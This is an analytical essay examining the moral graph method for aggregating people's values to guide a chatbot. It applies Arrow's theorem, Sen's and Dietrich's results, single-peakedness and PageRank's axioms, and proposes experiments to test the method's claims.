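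These oligarchy theorems would matter most if a moral graph had to be transitive. A democratic process should treat participants alike, so the oligarchy would have to include everybody, and an arrow would need unanimous support. If each person independently had a 95% chance of accepting an arrow, 15 people would all accept it about 46% of the time, and 100 people about 0.6% of the time. The graph would tend to lose arrows as more people took part, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues want a method that finds wiser values as participation grows.

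One could instead make the graph transitive afterwards by adding an arrow from A to C wherever arrows run from A to B and from B to C. But then votes on other pairs can create an arrow, which violates independence, and no participant may be willing to accept that arrow. For example, if one person draws only the arrow from A to B and another draws only the arrow from B to C, neither of them drew the added arrow.

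### Making sure there is a winner

Requiring every moral graph to have a clear top would bring back Arrow's dictator if independence and transitivity also hold. Designers might want this requirement because a chatbot needs a value to answer by. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, extends Arrow's theorem to rankings with incomparable options, provided that the collective ranking always has a top (an option at least as good as every other) or a bottom (one at least as bad as every other).

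Endriss and Grandi point out that an even weaker requirement has the same effect, namely that the collective graph must contain at least one arrow whenever every individual graph does. If one participant draws a single arrow from discipline to curiosity and another draws only the reverse, treating them alike would leave the collective graph empty, so a rule that meets the requirement has to favour one of them.

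The designers could settle for undominated values, those with no wiser value in the graph. A finite graph without loops always has at least one. But if every arrow needed everyone's support, there would be few arrows and many undominated values, and the chatbot would need another method to choose among those values.

Undominated values require only that the graph has no loops, not that it is transitive. Endriss and Grandi note that this weaker property is neither contagious, implicative nor disjunctive, so their theorems don't apply to it. But they report an argument by Fernando Tohmé and colleagues that the options are still very limited. The rules that work include oligarchies and rules that let each member of some group veto any arrow but don't let the group force one in. For example, an arrow might need a majority that includes every member of a particular committee. Giving everybody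 the same power means giving everybody a veto, so the rule again requires unanimity.

With a limited number of values, a high threshold can prevent loops without giving individuals a veto. Suppose *n* people with consistent judgments judge every pair among *k* values. Each person must reject at least one arrow in any loop, so the loop's arrows receive at least *n* rejections in total. Since the loop has at most *k* arrows, at least one of them has *n*/*k* or more rejections. A rule that adds an arrow only when fewer than *n*/*k* people reject it therefore never produces a loop.

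For three values, this means fewer than a third of the participants may reject an arrow. With 500 participants and 28 values, about a third of the trial's 85, at most 17 people may reject it. With all 85 values, the limit would be five. Because participants contribute the values, a larger trial would probably have more values as well as more voters. If it had as many values as voters, one rejection would block an arrow.

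Even this guarantee depends on the same people judging all the arrows in a loop, which the trial did not arrange. Fifteen people might agree that B is wiser than A, another fifteen that C is wiser than B, and a third fifteen that A is wiser than C. All three votes would be unanimous and no participant would have contradicted themselves, but the arrows would still form a loop. Requiring more agreement can't solve this problem, because the same people would have to judge connected pairs.

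### When independence ought to fail

If looser outputs offer so little, perhaps independence is the right condition to give up. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann in effect do so. They replace completeness with negative transitivity and let their rule violate independence where that condition would otherwise cause a conflict. Endriss and Grandi observe that replacing completeness can't be how the rule avoids Arrow's impossibility result, because negative transitivity, like completeness, is disjunctive. The rule must avoid the result by weakening independence.

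Negative transitivity is a poor fit for values. It requires that if curiosity is wiser than discipline, every other value is either wiser than discipline or less wise than curiosity, but a value such as a healthy family environment may well be neither.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Reputation Systems*, gives a positive reason for dropping independence. In a reputation system, the voters are also the options. Web pages link to other web pages, and traders rate other traders. If page *a* links to page *b*, that counts in favour of *b*, but it also gives more weight to the link from *b* to *c*. A new page can therefore change the order of two old ones for a good reason. Tennenholtz concludes that independence "is, and should be, false" in any reasonable system of this sort. (He has in mind the closely related requirement that adding options should leave the order of the old ones unchanged.)

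Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar argument when they compare PageRank to following job referrals. A referral from somebody who comes highly recommended deserves more weight, because a person who is good at a job is often a good judge of others who do it. But values can't recommend each other, and the arrow from discipline to curiosity records the votes of the people who happened to read that story, who may hold neither value. A high score for discipline, which comes from the many arrows pointing to it, doesn't show that the people who voted on its arrow to curiosity were good judges.

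The August 2023 idea was closer to a reputation system, because it passed Alice's vote on to Carla's value on the grounds that Alice had in effect called Betty wise. A procedure that followed this reasoning would have to give more weight to votes from participants whose own cards others rate highly. It would also need evidence that people with wiser values are better judges of other values. A woman who has faced a decision about abortion may know a lot about which values help in that situation, but less about which approach to homework is wiser. The 2024 rule for drawing arrows counts every vote equally, so PageRank passes on the standing of cards, not of the people who vote on them.

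Indirect comparisons might also be useful because direct ones are scarce. If nobody has compared A with C, votes that put B above A and C above B are some evidence that C is wiser than A. The strength of that evidence depends on how often wisdom carries over along a chain, and the example of the doctor who moved from telling patients everything to keeping them company shows that it can fail. This argument supports relying on indirect evidence only where direct evidence is missing or weak. If 200 people have compared A with C and 180 prefer A, a chain through B gives little reason to overrule them. PageRank doesn't make this distinction because its calculation doesn't include how many people voted on each arrow.

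Giving up independence doesn't remove every conflict between reasonable conditions either. Tennenholtz proposes three conditions for reputation systems. First, the system should rank the nodes of every possible graph. Second, it should rank *a* above *b* if the supporters of *a* are more important than the supporters of *b*. This is the case if each supporter of *b* can be matched with a different supporter of *a* who ranks at least as high, and *a* either has the higher-ranked supporter in some match or has a supporter left over. Third, if the system ranks *a* above *b* when the supporters of *a* aren't more important in this sense, at least one supporter of *a* must rank above at least one supporter of *b*.

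He proves that no system meets all three conditions, though any two of them are compatible. In his counterexample, *a* supports *b*, *b* supports *c*, *c* supports *a*, and a fourth node, *d*, also supports *a*. The counterexample needs the loop, because on graphs without loops one can satisfy all three conditions by comparing two nodes' highest-ranked supporters, then their second-highest if those tie, and so on. A node that runs out of supporters first ranks lower. The comparison always ends, because following arrows backwards eventually leads to nodes with no supporters. Deleting loops therefore removes this conflict, but it can violate the Pareto condition, as the parents' unanimous judgment about obedience showed.

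Rules without independence can also be vulnerable to strategic voting and agenda manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a moral graph, participants supply the agenda. Someone who wanted a particular value to win could submit several plausible but inferior alternatives, hoping that others would vote for an arrow from each of them to that value. The check for duplicates would not stop this if the inferior cards differed from one another, and every vote for those arrows could be sincere.

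## Whether reasons supply the information Arrow's theorem lacks

In a short appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues say they think social choice theory reaches impasses because its procedures use only people's preferences. A moral graph also records the values behind those preferences, how the values relate to each other and the contexts in which they apply. Klingefjord and colleagues believe this extra information could overcome the impasses, but they say a full argument is beyond the scope of their paper.

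The claim is most convincing when people's preferences conflict but their reasons are compatible. In the abortion scenario, a chatbot can't both tell the girl to follow her religious leader and take a pro-choice line. But participants who start from these positions may care about helping her find people with more life experience, or about letting her make her own choice without pressure, and one reply can do both. A rule that uses only the original preferences has to favour one side, while somebody who knows the reasons can look for a reply that satisfies both sides.

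This is a real benefit, but it comes from adding an option. People may still disagree about how to rank the longer list, and Arrow's theorem applies to any list of three or more options.

### What Sen meant by more information

For support, Klingefjord and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who says that Arrow's theorem showed the need to reformulate social choice problems, "perhaps through broadening its informational base". They cite his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, but the passage may be later, because in it Sen looks back on the theorem, related results and the discussion that followed. One possible source is his handbook chapter *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (2011), where he explains that procedures differ largely in which information they use and which they ignore. Majority rule, for example, uses votes but ignores how rich or poor the voters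 are and how intensely they feel.

*The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's Nobel lecture (1999), describes how economists came to work with so little information. Followers of Jeremy Bentham added up people's utilities, which meant comparing one person's gains with another's losses. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that such comparisons had no scientific basis. This left only each person's own ranking of the options, which works much like a ballot. Arrow proved his theorem for such rankings.

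Sen then worked out which additional information would help. Suppose we know how well each of the three parents' families would fare if a chatbot used each value:

| | Family harmony | Curiosity | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Second parent | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Third parent | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers match the rankings that produced the majority cycle. If all three families' numbers are on the same scale, we can add them up, and curiosity wins. Or we can choose the value under which the worst-off family does best, which is discipline. Either rule gives a complete and transitive ranking, and the order of any two values doesn't depend on the numbers for the third.

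Suppose instead that each family has its own scale, so the numbers show how strongly a parent prefers one value to another but can't be compared across families. We could then triple the third parent's numbers to 18, 6 and 27 without changing anything about the families, but both results would change. The totals become 28, 23 and 33, so discipline wins. The lowest numbers become 1, 6 and 3, so the worst-off rule picks curiosity.

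Sen proved that no other rule gets around this problem: Arrow's conditions still conflict if strength of preference isn't comparable between people. This is because independence lets a rule use only the numbers for the two values it is comparing. For the first parent, these are 9 for family harmony and 8 for curiosity. Since the scale is private, we can multiply both by eight and subtract 63 without changing their meaning, which gives 9 and 1. The two numbers therefore show which value the parent prefers, but not whether the preference is slight or strong. Comparing them with the number for discipline would show this, but independence rules that out.

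Comparisons between people remove the conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being able to compare people's levels of welfare, or their gains and losses, is enough. A zero point with the same meaning for everyone would also be enough.

Moral graphs contain no such comparisons of welfare, but that alone doesn't refute Klingefjord and colleagues. In *On the informational basis of social choice*, Fleurbaey questions the consensus that escaping Arrow's theorem requires comparisons between people, and proposes a broader concept of informational basis. Other information might also help, provided the aggregation rule uses it.

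### What goes into the count

The procedure ignores the content of the cards once people have voted, and the votes contain little information. A participant who says that the narrator of a story became wiser has compared two values, but hasn't said how much wiser the new value is or how its advantage compares with anything another participant has in mind.

The count does use contexts, because each arrow belongs to one. But contexts only divide the judgments into separate problems, and Arrow's conditions can conflict within each problem.

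Another question in the trial came closer to providing a common zero point. Participants saw six of the cards and picked the ones they thought wise to apply in their scenario. Counting how often people picked each card would give a ranking, and a third card wouldn't affect the order of two others as long as people judged each card on its own. But this works only if "wise to apply" means the same to everyone. Two cards that everybody picked would also tie, even if everybody thought one of them wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues instead choose the winning values from the arrows.

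### Voting on the reasons

A different procedure could ask people to vote on the reasons as well. GPT-4 built the astronomy story on two reasons, but participants voted only on the finished story. Suppose instead that three participants judge each reason, and consider curiosity wiser only if they accept both:

| | Discipline is really about achievement | Curiosity serves achievement better | Curiosity is wiser |
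|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second participant | Yes | No | No |
| Third participant | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A direct vote rejects the arrow from discipline to curiosity, but a majority accepts each reason for it. A rule that decided on the arrow using the votes on reasons would therefore include it.

Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, studies rules of this kind. He replaces independence with a weaker condition, under which the group's judgment on a proposition may depend only on people's judgments about what is relevant to it, including the reasons for it. One sensible rule that satisfies this condition has the group vote on the most basic reasons first and work towards the conclusions, voting again only where its earlier decisions leave a question open. Dietrich shows that this always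 gives consistent results if anything relevant to a reason is also relevant to the conclusions that rest on it, and if separate lines of reasoning do not constrain each other logically.

Moral graphs may not meet the second requirement. Suppose the three parents agree that their values are all about achievement, but disagree, in the same pattern as before, about which value serves it best. Majorities then form a cycle among the reasons themselves.

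Dietrich also proves several impossibility theorems for his weaker condition. He relaxes the Pareto condition too, so that the group must follow a unanimous judgment only if it has just one possible explanation, which excludes spurious unanimity. Yet if the propositions constrain each other tightly enough, only dictatorships satisfy his conditions. Arrow's theorem follows as a special case.

In one of Dietrich's examples, a group has to estimate inflation and two other economic quantities, and choose between two equations that link them. If the group's position on each matter may depend only on people's positions on that matter, only a dictatorship meets his conditions. The group could avoid this by settling the other two quantities and the equation first and then calculating inflation, because the reasoning runs in one direction, from independent premises to a conclusion. Comparisons among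 values don't have such an obvious starting point, since a judgment comparing curiosity with discipline can constrain one comparing discipline with family harmony, and vice versa.

Dietrich concludes that weakening independence "does not generally free us from impossibility". His theorems' assumptions depend on how the reasons and conclusions are connected, so the theorems don't show that every system of reasons must fail. To support the appendix's claim, Klingefjord and colleagues would have to specify those connections and a rule that uses them.

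### How reasons could make cycles rare

A better defense of the claim is that reasons might change what people think before anyone counts their votes. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that can handle every possible profile. If people's judgments rarely formed the profiles that make majority rule fail, it would usually work without any extra information. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2014) recommends interactive public reasoning alongside a richer informational base, and suggests studying which clusters of rankings cause trouble for which voting procedures.

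The best-known profiles that avoid trouble are *single-peaked*. A profile is single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With tax rates, for example, a socialist may want a high rate and a libertarian a low one, but neither is likely to rank a middling rate last.

The three parents' rankings don't fit any line, because each value comes last for one of them. Now suppose the third parent still puts discipline first but comes to think curiosity wiser than family harmony. Nobody puts curiosity last any more, so we can place it between the other two on the line. The parents still have three different favourites, but curiosity beats each alternative two to one.

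Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur when a profile is single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle of the line (the median voter) beats every other option. The median voter prefers it to any rival, as does everyone on the other side of the median from that rival, and together they form a majority.

Eighty-five values about homework, abortion and riots are unlikely to fit on one line, but Sen showed in 1966 that a weaker condition is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majorities are transitive if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

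If everybody judges curiosity wiser than discipline, nobody ranks discipline first in any set of three values that includes both. One unanimous arrow in a moral graph is therefore enough to prevent a majority cycle among those three values. Near-unanimity also helps. Each person with a consistent ranking must reject at least one arrow in a cycle of three, so support for the three arrows can't add up to more than 200%. If 95% of people accept one of them, the other two can average at most 52.5% support.

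The trial's graph has too few arrows to provide much protection of this kind. If the 85 values and 100 arrows were divided evenly among the three scenarios, at most about a quarter of the sets of three values within a scenario would contain an arrow. We don't know whether people would agree about the other sets.

### Whether deliberation produces such agreement

Several theorists, including John Dryzek and Christian List in 2003, have suggested that deliberation can make rankings single-peaked by leading people to focus on a shared dimension. They call this a *meta-agreement*, in which people agree about what is at stake even if they still disagree about what to do.

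List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) examined evidence from deliberative opinion polls, which ask participants for their preferences before and after group discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence as consistent with the hypothesis, but adds that the hypothesis needs more empirical work. It also cites Ottonelli and Porello (2013), who critically assess meta-agreement.

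Meta-agreement requires people to agree on a single dimension and on where each value lies along it, and then to rank the values by distance from their own favourite. Agreeing that homework is about both achievement and family life isn't enough. A parent who cares about two dimensions may have a sensible ranking that doesn't fit a single dimension. If deliberation removes such rankings by getting people to overlook one of the dimensions, it makes majority rule more consistent, but people neglect something they had good reason to care about.

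The moral graph procedure also involves much less deliberation than a deliberative poll. Participants talk to a chatbot and read three stories, but they don't talk to each other or hear anyone object to a story. Afterwards, 70.3% told Klingefjord and colleagues they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These answers are encouraging, but they don't show that the participants' judgments had become easier to combine. Testing that would have required asking people to compare the same values before and after they read the stories.

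### What the trial's agreement shows

The trial's best evidence for the claim is that participants disputed the direction of only 2 of the 71 arrows with enough votes to consider, or about 3%. The 2024 paper similarly reports leaving conflicts open about 4% of the time. If people agreed this much about a random selection of pairs, majority cycles would probably be rare.

But the pairs weren't random, because GPT-4 had selected them as plausible gains in wisdom. The two discarded arrows also don't include pairs on which the answers were merely scattered, or pairs that people considered unrelated.

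Klingefjord and colleagues say they get a coherent graph on divisive topics because the process avoids conflict. The interview replaces slogans with values, and the contexts separate values that suit different situations. Where a real conflict remains, people may be able to agree on a value that balances both sides.

Some of this avoidance is useful, since people often argue over slogans when they care about similar things. But it may only postpone some of the disagreement. Edelman and Klingefjord expect people always to disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but think people agree more on the slightly more abstract question of what it should take into account. A chatbot still has to respond, and two people who both want it to consider the girl's relationship with her faith may disagree about whether its answer should discourage an abortion.

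Edelman and Klingefjord also report many cases where a Republican and a Democrat who had voted for different values agreed on a third. This kind of agreement would help majority rule. If everyone thinks the third value is wiser than at least one of the other two, nobody ranks it last, and majorities can't form a cycle among the three.

However, their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They searched the data for cases where a Republican had voted for value A and judged C wiser than A, while a Democrat had voted for B and judged C wiser than B. Neither person needed to have compared C with the value the other voted for. Matches are also easy to find in a trial of this size. If 150 people from each party took part, they would form 22,500 cross-party pairs, and some would match by chance. It would be more informative to know how often cross-party pairs agree when both people have judged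 all three values, and whether they agree less often than same-party pairs.

### Telling each story both ways

The most serious problem with the agreement data is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make one direction look plausible. Suppose 70% of readers accept any well-told story of moral growth, and the other 30% are evenly divided about whether discipline or curiosity is wiser. A story about moving from discipline to curiosity would then get 85% approval, and so would a story about moving from curiosity to discipline. Either result alone would look like broad agreement.

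This possibility is easy to test. For each pair of values, somebody writes two stories of similar length, one for each direction, and randomly chosen groups of participants each read one. People who don't know the purpose of the test rate how vivid and believable both stories are, to make sure that the reverse story isn't simply worse. The difference between the two approval rates measures how much the direction matters. In the example it is zero. If the undecided 30% all came to favour curiosity, approval would be 100% for the original story and 70% for the reverse, a difference of 30 percentage points.

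The test would need a larger trial. About 80 readers per story would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 80% and 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing all 71 candidate arrows would take about 11,400 judgments, or 3,800 participants who judge three stories each. A random sample of 20 arrows would need fewer than 1,100 participants.

Another group could read both stories about a pair of values, in random order, before deciding which value is wiser or whether neither is. This would be closer to both Taylor's standard and deliberation, because participants would read the best case for each side.

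Researchers could test the effect on majority cycles at the same time. Participants would rank three values for one context, without ties, then read stories in both directions about each pair and rank the values again. Researchers would find the line that fits the most participants and check whether it fits more of them after the reading. The share it fits before the reading matters because, with three values, some line always fits at least two-thirds of the rankings. (At least one value comes last for no more than a third of the participants, and a line with that value in the middle fits everyone else.) An increase from 70% to 90% would be good evidence that reasons make people's judgments easier to combine. A comparison group should read stories in only one direction. If its rankings converged just as much, persuasive writing could explain the effect without any exchange of reasons.

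## How PageRank picks the wisest value

Even if every arrow in a moral graph recorded a sound judgment, the arrows alone would often not determine a single winner, because there may be several values that no other value was judged wiser than. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank to pick the winner, but it can pick a value that everybody judged less wise than another.

### A walk towards wiser values

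PageRank scores a value by how often a random walker on the graph is there in the long run. The walker starts at a random value. At each step, they either follow an arrow to a value that participants judged wiser, choosing at random if there are several, or jump to a random value. The damping factor is the fixed probability of following an arrow. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) mentions 0.85 and 0.9 as usual settings.

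They define the score of a value *v* as

*PR*(*v*) = *b*(*v*) + *d* × Σ *PR*(*u*) / *out*(*u*)

Here *d* is the damping factor, and the sum runs over every value *u* that has an arrow to *v*. *out*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*, so PageRank divides each value's support equally among the values directly above it. Each value has a base weight, *b*(*v*), which is 1 for every value if there is no reason to favour any from the start.

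The scores are easier to work out if walkers stop instead of jumping. One walker starts at each value, and a value's score is the expected number of visits to it. Suppose arrows run from A to B and from B to C, and the damping factor is 0.85. A gets a visit only from its own walker, so it scores 1. B gets one visit from its own walker and has an 85% chance of one from A's, so it scores 1.85. C wins with a score of 1 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 2.57.

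Klingefjord and colleagues don't give a damping factor or say what happens when the walker reaches a dead end, a value with no arrows leading away. Edelman and Klingefjord refer readers to the project's code for the details of aggregation, and OpenAI has shared the code its grant teams wrote. The treatment of dead ends matters more than the exact damping factor. Many implementations send the walker from a dead end to a random value, which multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the order unchanged. Letting the walker stay at the dead end can produce a different winner.

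### Alice's vote and delegated voting

The paper uses PageRank because it lets votes build on each other. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. If people voted for their favourite values, the first participant's vote would help only A. With PageRank, it also helps D, because walkers who go from B to A may continue to D.

The idea goes back to the August 2023 argument that if Alice defers to Betty and Betty defers to Carla, Alice's vote should pass to Carla's value. Edelman and Klingefjord thought this especially fair when the graph has no loops, because participants then roughly agree on which values are wiser. They proposed a setting, *h*, for how far votes should travel. Ideally, the model would be wiser than most users would expect, but its behaviour would still seem grounded in what they contributed.

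PageRank's damping factor partly does this. At 0.85, a vote keeps 85% of its strength after one step, 72% after two and 44% after five. Some discount is reasonable, since a long chain is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. But it also means Alice's walker gives the most credit to the least wise value in the chain: 1 to her own, 0.85 to Betty's and 0.72 to Carla's.

In delegated voting, also known as liquid democracy, each voter either votes directly or hands their vote to somebody they trust, who may hand it on again. If Alice delegates to Betty and Betty to Carla, Carla casts three votes and the other two cast none. Under PageRank, by contrast, Betty's value would still be credited with the walker's visit from Alice's value after the walker moved on to Carla's.

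Delegated voting also starts with one vote per person, whereas PageRank with equal base weights starts with one walker per card. In the abortion scenario, 60 participants mentioned they had had or considered an abortion, and about 13 of them arrived at the card "Informed Autonomy". That card would have started with the same weight as a card from a single participant.

The biggest difference is who defers. The August 2023 design asked participants whether another value was more comprehensive than *their own*, so Alice's answer could pass on her vote. In the trial, the people who voted on the arrow from Betty's card to Carla's may never have held Betty's value. Without deference, the case for passing votes along rests entirely on wisdom carrying over from one arrow to the next.

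### A winner that everyone judged less wise

An invented example shows how PageRank can go wrong even if "wiser than" is transitive. In the context "when motivation is an issue", participants judge curiosity (M, for middle) wiser than each of four other values: discipline, rewards, praise and a fixed timetable. They also unanimously judge two values wiser than curiosity: building on projects the child has already started (T1) and learning alongside the child (T2).

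The four lower values score 1 each. The others score

M = 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.4

T1 = T2 = 1 + 0.85 × 4.4 / 2 = 2.87

So the chatbot would answer according to M, although everybody judged both T1 and T2 wiser than M. This violates the Pareto condition. A different damping factor wouldn't help. Even with a factor of 1, M would score 5, while T1 and T2 would score 3.5 each.

With two values above M, M needs only one value below it to rank first, not the four in the example. M then scores 1.85, and the two values above it score about 1.79 each. With only one value above M, M needs seven values below it to rank first, and it then leads by 6.95 to 6.91.

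M wins because the support it passes along its outgoing arrows is split between T1 and T2, while its own score doesn't drop because of those arrows. This makes sense for web pages, since linking to a better page doesn't make a page worse. But in a moral graph, an arrow leading away from a value is evidence against choosing it.

The violation depends on missing comparisons. Suppose everyone had judged every pair of values, and each person's judgments formed a ranking. Anyone who considered M wiser than discipline would also consider T1 wiser than discipline, because they put T1 above M. T1 would receive an arrow from every value that has an arrow to M, and from M itself, so it would have to score higher than M. With complete rankings, the procedure can violate the Pareto condition only because it deletes loops, but the trial's arrows linked fewer than 3% of the possible pairs.

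The order of the values below the winner could matter too. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways of training a model on the graph. One is to look up the highest-ranked value for the context and rate responses by how well they follow it. The other is to write a response for every value that applies and train the model to prefer some responses to others according to the values' positions in the graph. If "position" means PageRank score, the second method would train the model to prefer responses based on M to responses based on T1, which is the opposite of what everybody said. Training only on pairs that an arrow connects would avoid this and wouldn't require PageRank.

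### Near-copies of a losing value

Adding several versions of a losing value to the graph can also change PageRank's winner. In this example, the context is "when a friend shows you their work". Value X is helping the friend assess the work for themselves, and value Y is telling the truth with care. Participants judge X wiser than three other values (praising effort, correcting technique and comparing the work with the best examples) and Y wiser than one, bluntness. Nobody compares X with Y. X scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 and Y scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, so X wins.

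Three more participants submit cards for frankness, plain speaking and not sugar-coating anything. These cards differ slightly from bluntness, and participants judge Y wiser than each of them. Y's score rises to 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.4, so it overtakes X, although nobody has compared X with Y or changed their mind.

The moral graph procedure seems likely to create such families of cards because its test for duplicates is strict. Klingefjord and colleagues show three separate cards for honesty, called "Epistemic Humility", "Honest Exchange" and "Embodied Authenticity". They consider the distinctions a strength because people who say they value honesty can mean different things by it. The distinctions help a chatbot that has to follow one of the cards, but with PageRank each card also adds a walker. Because GPT-4 groups related cards before it writes stories, it may well compare several near-copies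 with the same wiser value.

Although copies of a losing value help whatever beats it, near-copies at the top of the graph split the winning value's support. If T1 and T2 in the motivation example were two versions of the same value, merging them would give that value a score of 1 + 0.85 × 4.4 = 4.74, enough to beat M.

One could defend Y's victory by noting that more people started from values that lead to it. If one person submitted each card, five people hold Y or something below it, and four hold X or something below it. The Alice argument supports counting people this way. But then the choice between X and Y depends on how many people start in each part of the graph, and a value that corrects a common mistake beats one that corrects a rare mistake. Klingefjord and colleagues' complaint that voting selects "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge" applies here too.

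### A walker who stays at the top

Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution*, adapt PageRank to choose winners from pairwise comparisons, some of which may be missing. In their version, a walker who reaches an undominated option stays there, because the usual jump from dead ends can stop such an option from winning. They also let the damping factor approach 1. On the web, damping represents the chance that a person gets bored and goes elsewhere, but Brandt and Fischer want the choice of a winner to depend only on the comparisons.

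In a graph without loops, every walker now ends up at an undominated value and stays there. A value's score is the share of walkers who finish at it:

| | PageRank with damping 0.85 | Walker stays, damping close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: M | 4.4 | 0 |
| Motivation: T1 and T2 | 2.87 each | 1/2 each |
| Feedback: X and Y | 3.55 and 1.85 | 4/6 and 2/6 |
| Feedback with near-copies: X and Y | 3.55 and 4.4 | 4/9 and 5/9 |

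This corrects the result of the motivation example, because all seven walkers leave M and the values below it. It doesn't correct the feedback example. With the original six values, four walkers finish at X and two at Y. The three near-copies add three walkers that all finish at Y, so Y ends with five walkers and X with four.

Brandt and Fischer prove that the winners under their variant always belong to two sets that social choice theorists use to identify reasonable winners. The *Schwartz set* combines all groups whose members lose to no option outside the group, counting only groups that contain no smaller group of this kind. In a graph without loops, each of these groups is a single undominated value, so the Schwartz set is the set of all undominated values.

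The *uncovered set* contains every option that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats, and loses only to options that beat both. Since an undominated value loses to nothing, nothing can cover it. Membership in the uncovered set therefore adds a safeguard only when the graph has loops.

The variant is also *monotonic*, which means a winning value can't lose because participants judge it wiser than more values or judge fewer values wiser than it. Without this property, a vote in favour of a winning value could make it lose.

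But the variant fails other standard tests. One is independence of the losers, which requires the winners to stay the same if only the comparisons among losing options change. The feedback example shows this failure, because the near-copies, bluntness and Y were all losing before Y overtook X. Another is a weak form of *composition-consistency*, which concerns a group of options that have the same relations to everything outside the group. Changing a comparison between two members of the group shouldn't affect which outside options win or whether any member of the group wins.

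To see why this matters, suppose the graph in the motivation example also contains an undominated value Z, with four other values directly below it. There are now 12 walkers, and five of them finish at Z. The other seven split evenly between T1 and T2, averaging 3.5 each, so Z wins. If participants then judge T2 wiser than T1, all seven finish at T2, and T2 beats Z. Whether the chatbot uses Z therefore depends on a comparison between two values unrelated to Z.

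Brandt and Fischer cite as an advantage of PageRank that it can narrow the choice much further than other rules. For any set of five or more options, they describe a graph from which PageRank picks one winner, although every fully composition-consistent rule declares all the options winners. In that graph, three groups of options beat each other in a circle, and PageRank gives each group a third of the total score. One group has a single member, which wins because its third isn't split. PageRank picks a single winner here only because the number of copies in a group affects each member's score.

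### Whether the axioms suit values

The theory of ranking systems offers another way to decide whether PageRank is appropriate. A theorist lists simple properties, or axioms, and proves that only one method has all of them. Anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere can then check whether the axioms make sense there. Was and Skibski prove such a theorem for PageRank with six axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | Suitable for values? |
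|---|---|---|
| Node Deletion | Removing a value that has no arrows changes no other score | Yes |
| Edge Deletion | Removing an arrow changes scores only for values that a walker can reach from where it starts | Only in part |
| Edge Multiplication | Replacing each arrow that leaves a value with the same number of copies changes nothing | Not if arrows represent votes |
| Edge Swap | If two values have equal scores and equally many arrows leading away, one arrow from each can trade destinations without changing any score | Only if the evidence for both arrows is equally good |
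| Node Redirect | Merging two values whose outgoing arrows are the same adds up their base weights and scores, and changes no other score | Yes |
| Baseline | A value that has no arrows scores its base weight | Yes, if there is a good reason for the base weights |

Edge Deletion is the main problem, although it sensibly implies that an arrow between two approaches to homework can't affect values in an unconnected part of the graph. In a graph without loops, a walker who leaves a value never returns to it, so the arrows leading away from a value can't affect its score. This is why M's score doesn't fall when everybody judges T1 and T2 wiser. Brandt and Fischer's variant corrects the result by violating Edge Deletion. It gives M a score of 0, but would give it 5/7 if we removed its two outgoing arrows.

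Was and Skibski themselves question Edge Multiplication for tennis rankings. Some researchers have ranked players by drawing an arrow from the loser of each match to the winner and running PageRank. If the top player repeated each of their losses another thousand times, no score would change and they would still come first. On the web, the axiom is useful because it prevents a page from gaining influence by repeating its links.

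Moral graphs would also have the tennis problem if each arrow represented one vote. If T1 were the only value above M, it would get the same score whether 15 people or 1,500 had judged it wiser. The number of votes would matter only in dividing M's support among several wiser values. Klingefjord and colleagues formally define an arrow as one user's judgment, but elsewhere they draw an arrow when a majority agrees.

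Edge Swap causes a similar difficulty when each pair of values has at most one arrow. An arrow that 15 out of 15 people supported counts as much as one that 8 out of 15 supported, if the lower values they start from have the same score and the same number of outgoing arrows.

Node Redirect helps explain the feedback example. Bluntness and its three near-copies each have a single arrow, to Y, so the axiom allows us to merge them. The merged value gets their combined base weight of 4, and Y still scores 4.4. But if every card gets a base weight of 1, the four values together weigh 4 before merging and only 1 afterwards. PageRank itself treats copies consistently, and the problem comes from setting base weights by the number of cards.

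Was and Skibski report that in 2005 Altman and Tennenholtz found axioms for the ranking produced by a simplified form of PageRank. That form works only when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a walker can get from any node to any other by following arrows. A graph with more than one node and no loops is never strongly connected, so the 2005 result can't justify using PageRank on a moral graph whose loops have been deleted.

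PageRank also violates one of the conditions Tennenholtz proposed for reputation systems. It ranks M above T1, even though T1's only supporter is M itself, which ranks higher than any of its own four supporters.

For graphs without loops, we could instead rank values by comparing their highest-ranked supporters first. This rule always puts a value above everything that has an arrow to it, so it gives the right result in the motivation example. But it always favours the value at the top of the longest chain. A value three steps up would beat one that participants had directly judged wiser than 20 others. GPT-4 chooses which stories to write, so the length of a chain depends more on its choices than on anybody's wisdom.

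### Merging cards or keeping several winners

Klingefjord and colleagues could address near-copies by merging more cards. This would make the feedback example harder to produce, but a looser test for merging would also erase distinctions that participants care about. For example, someone who attends to the limits of their evidence and someone who attends to whether their words feel authentic might both object to sharing a card for "honesty".

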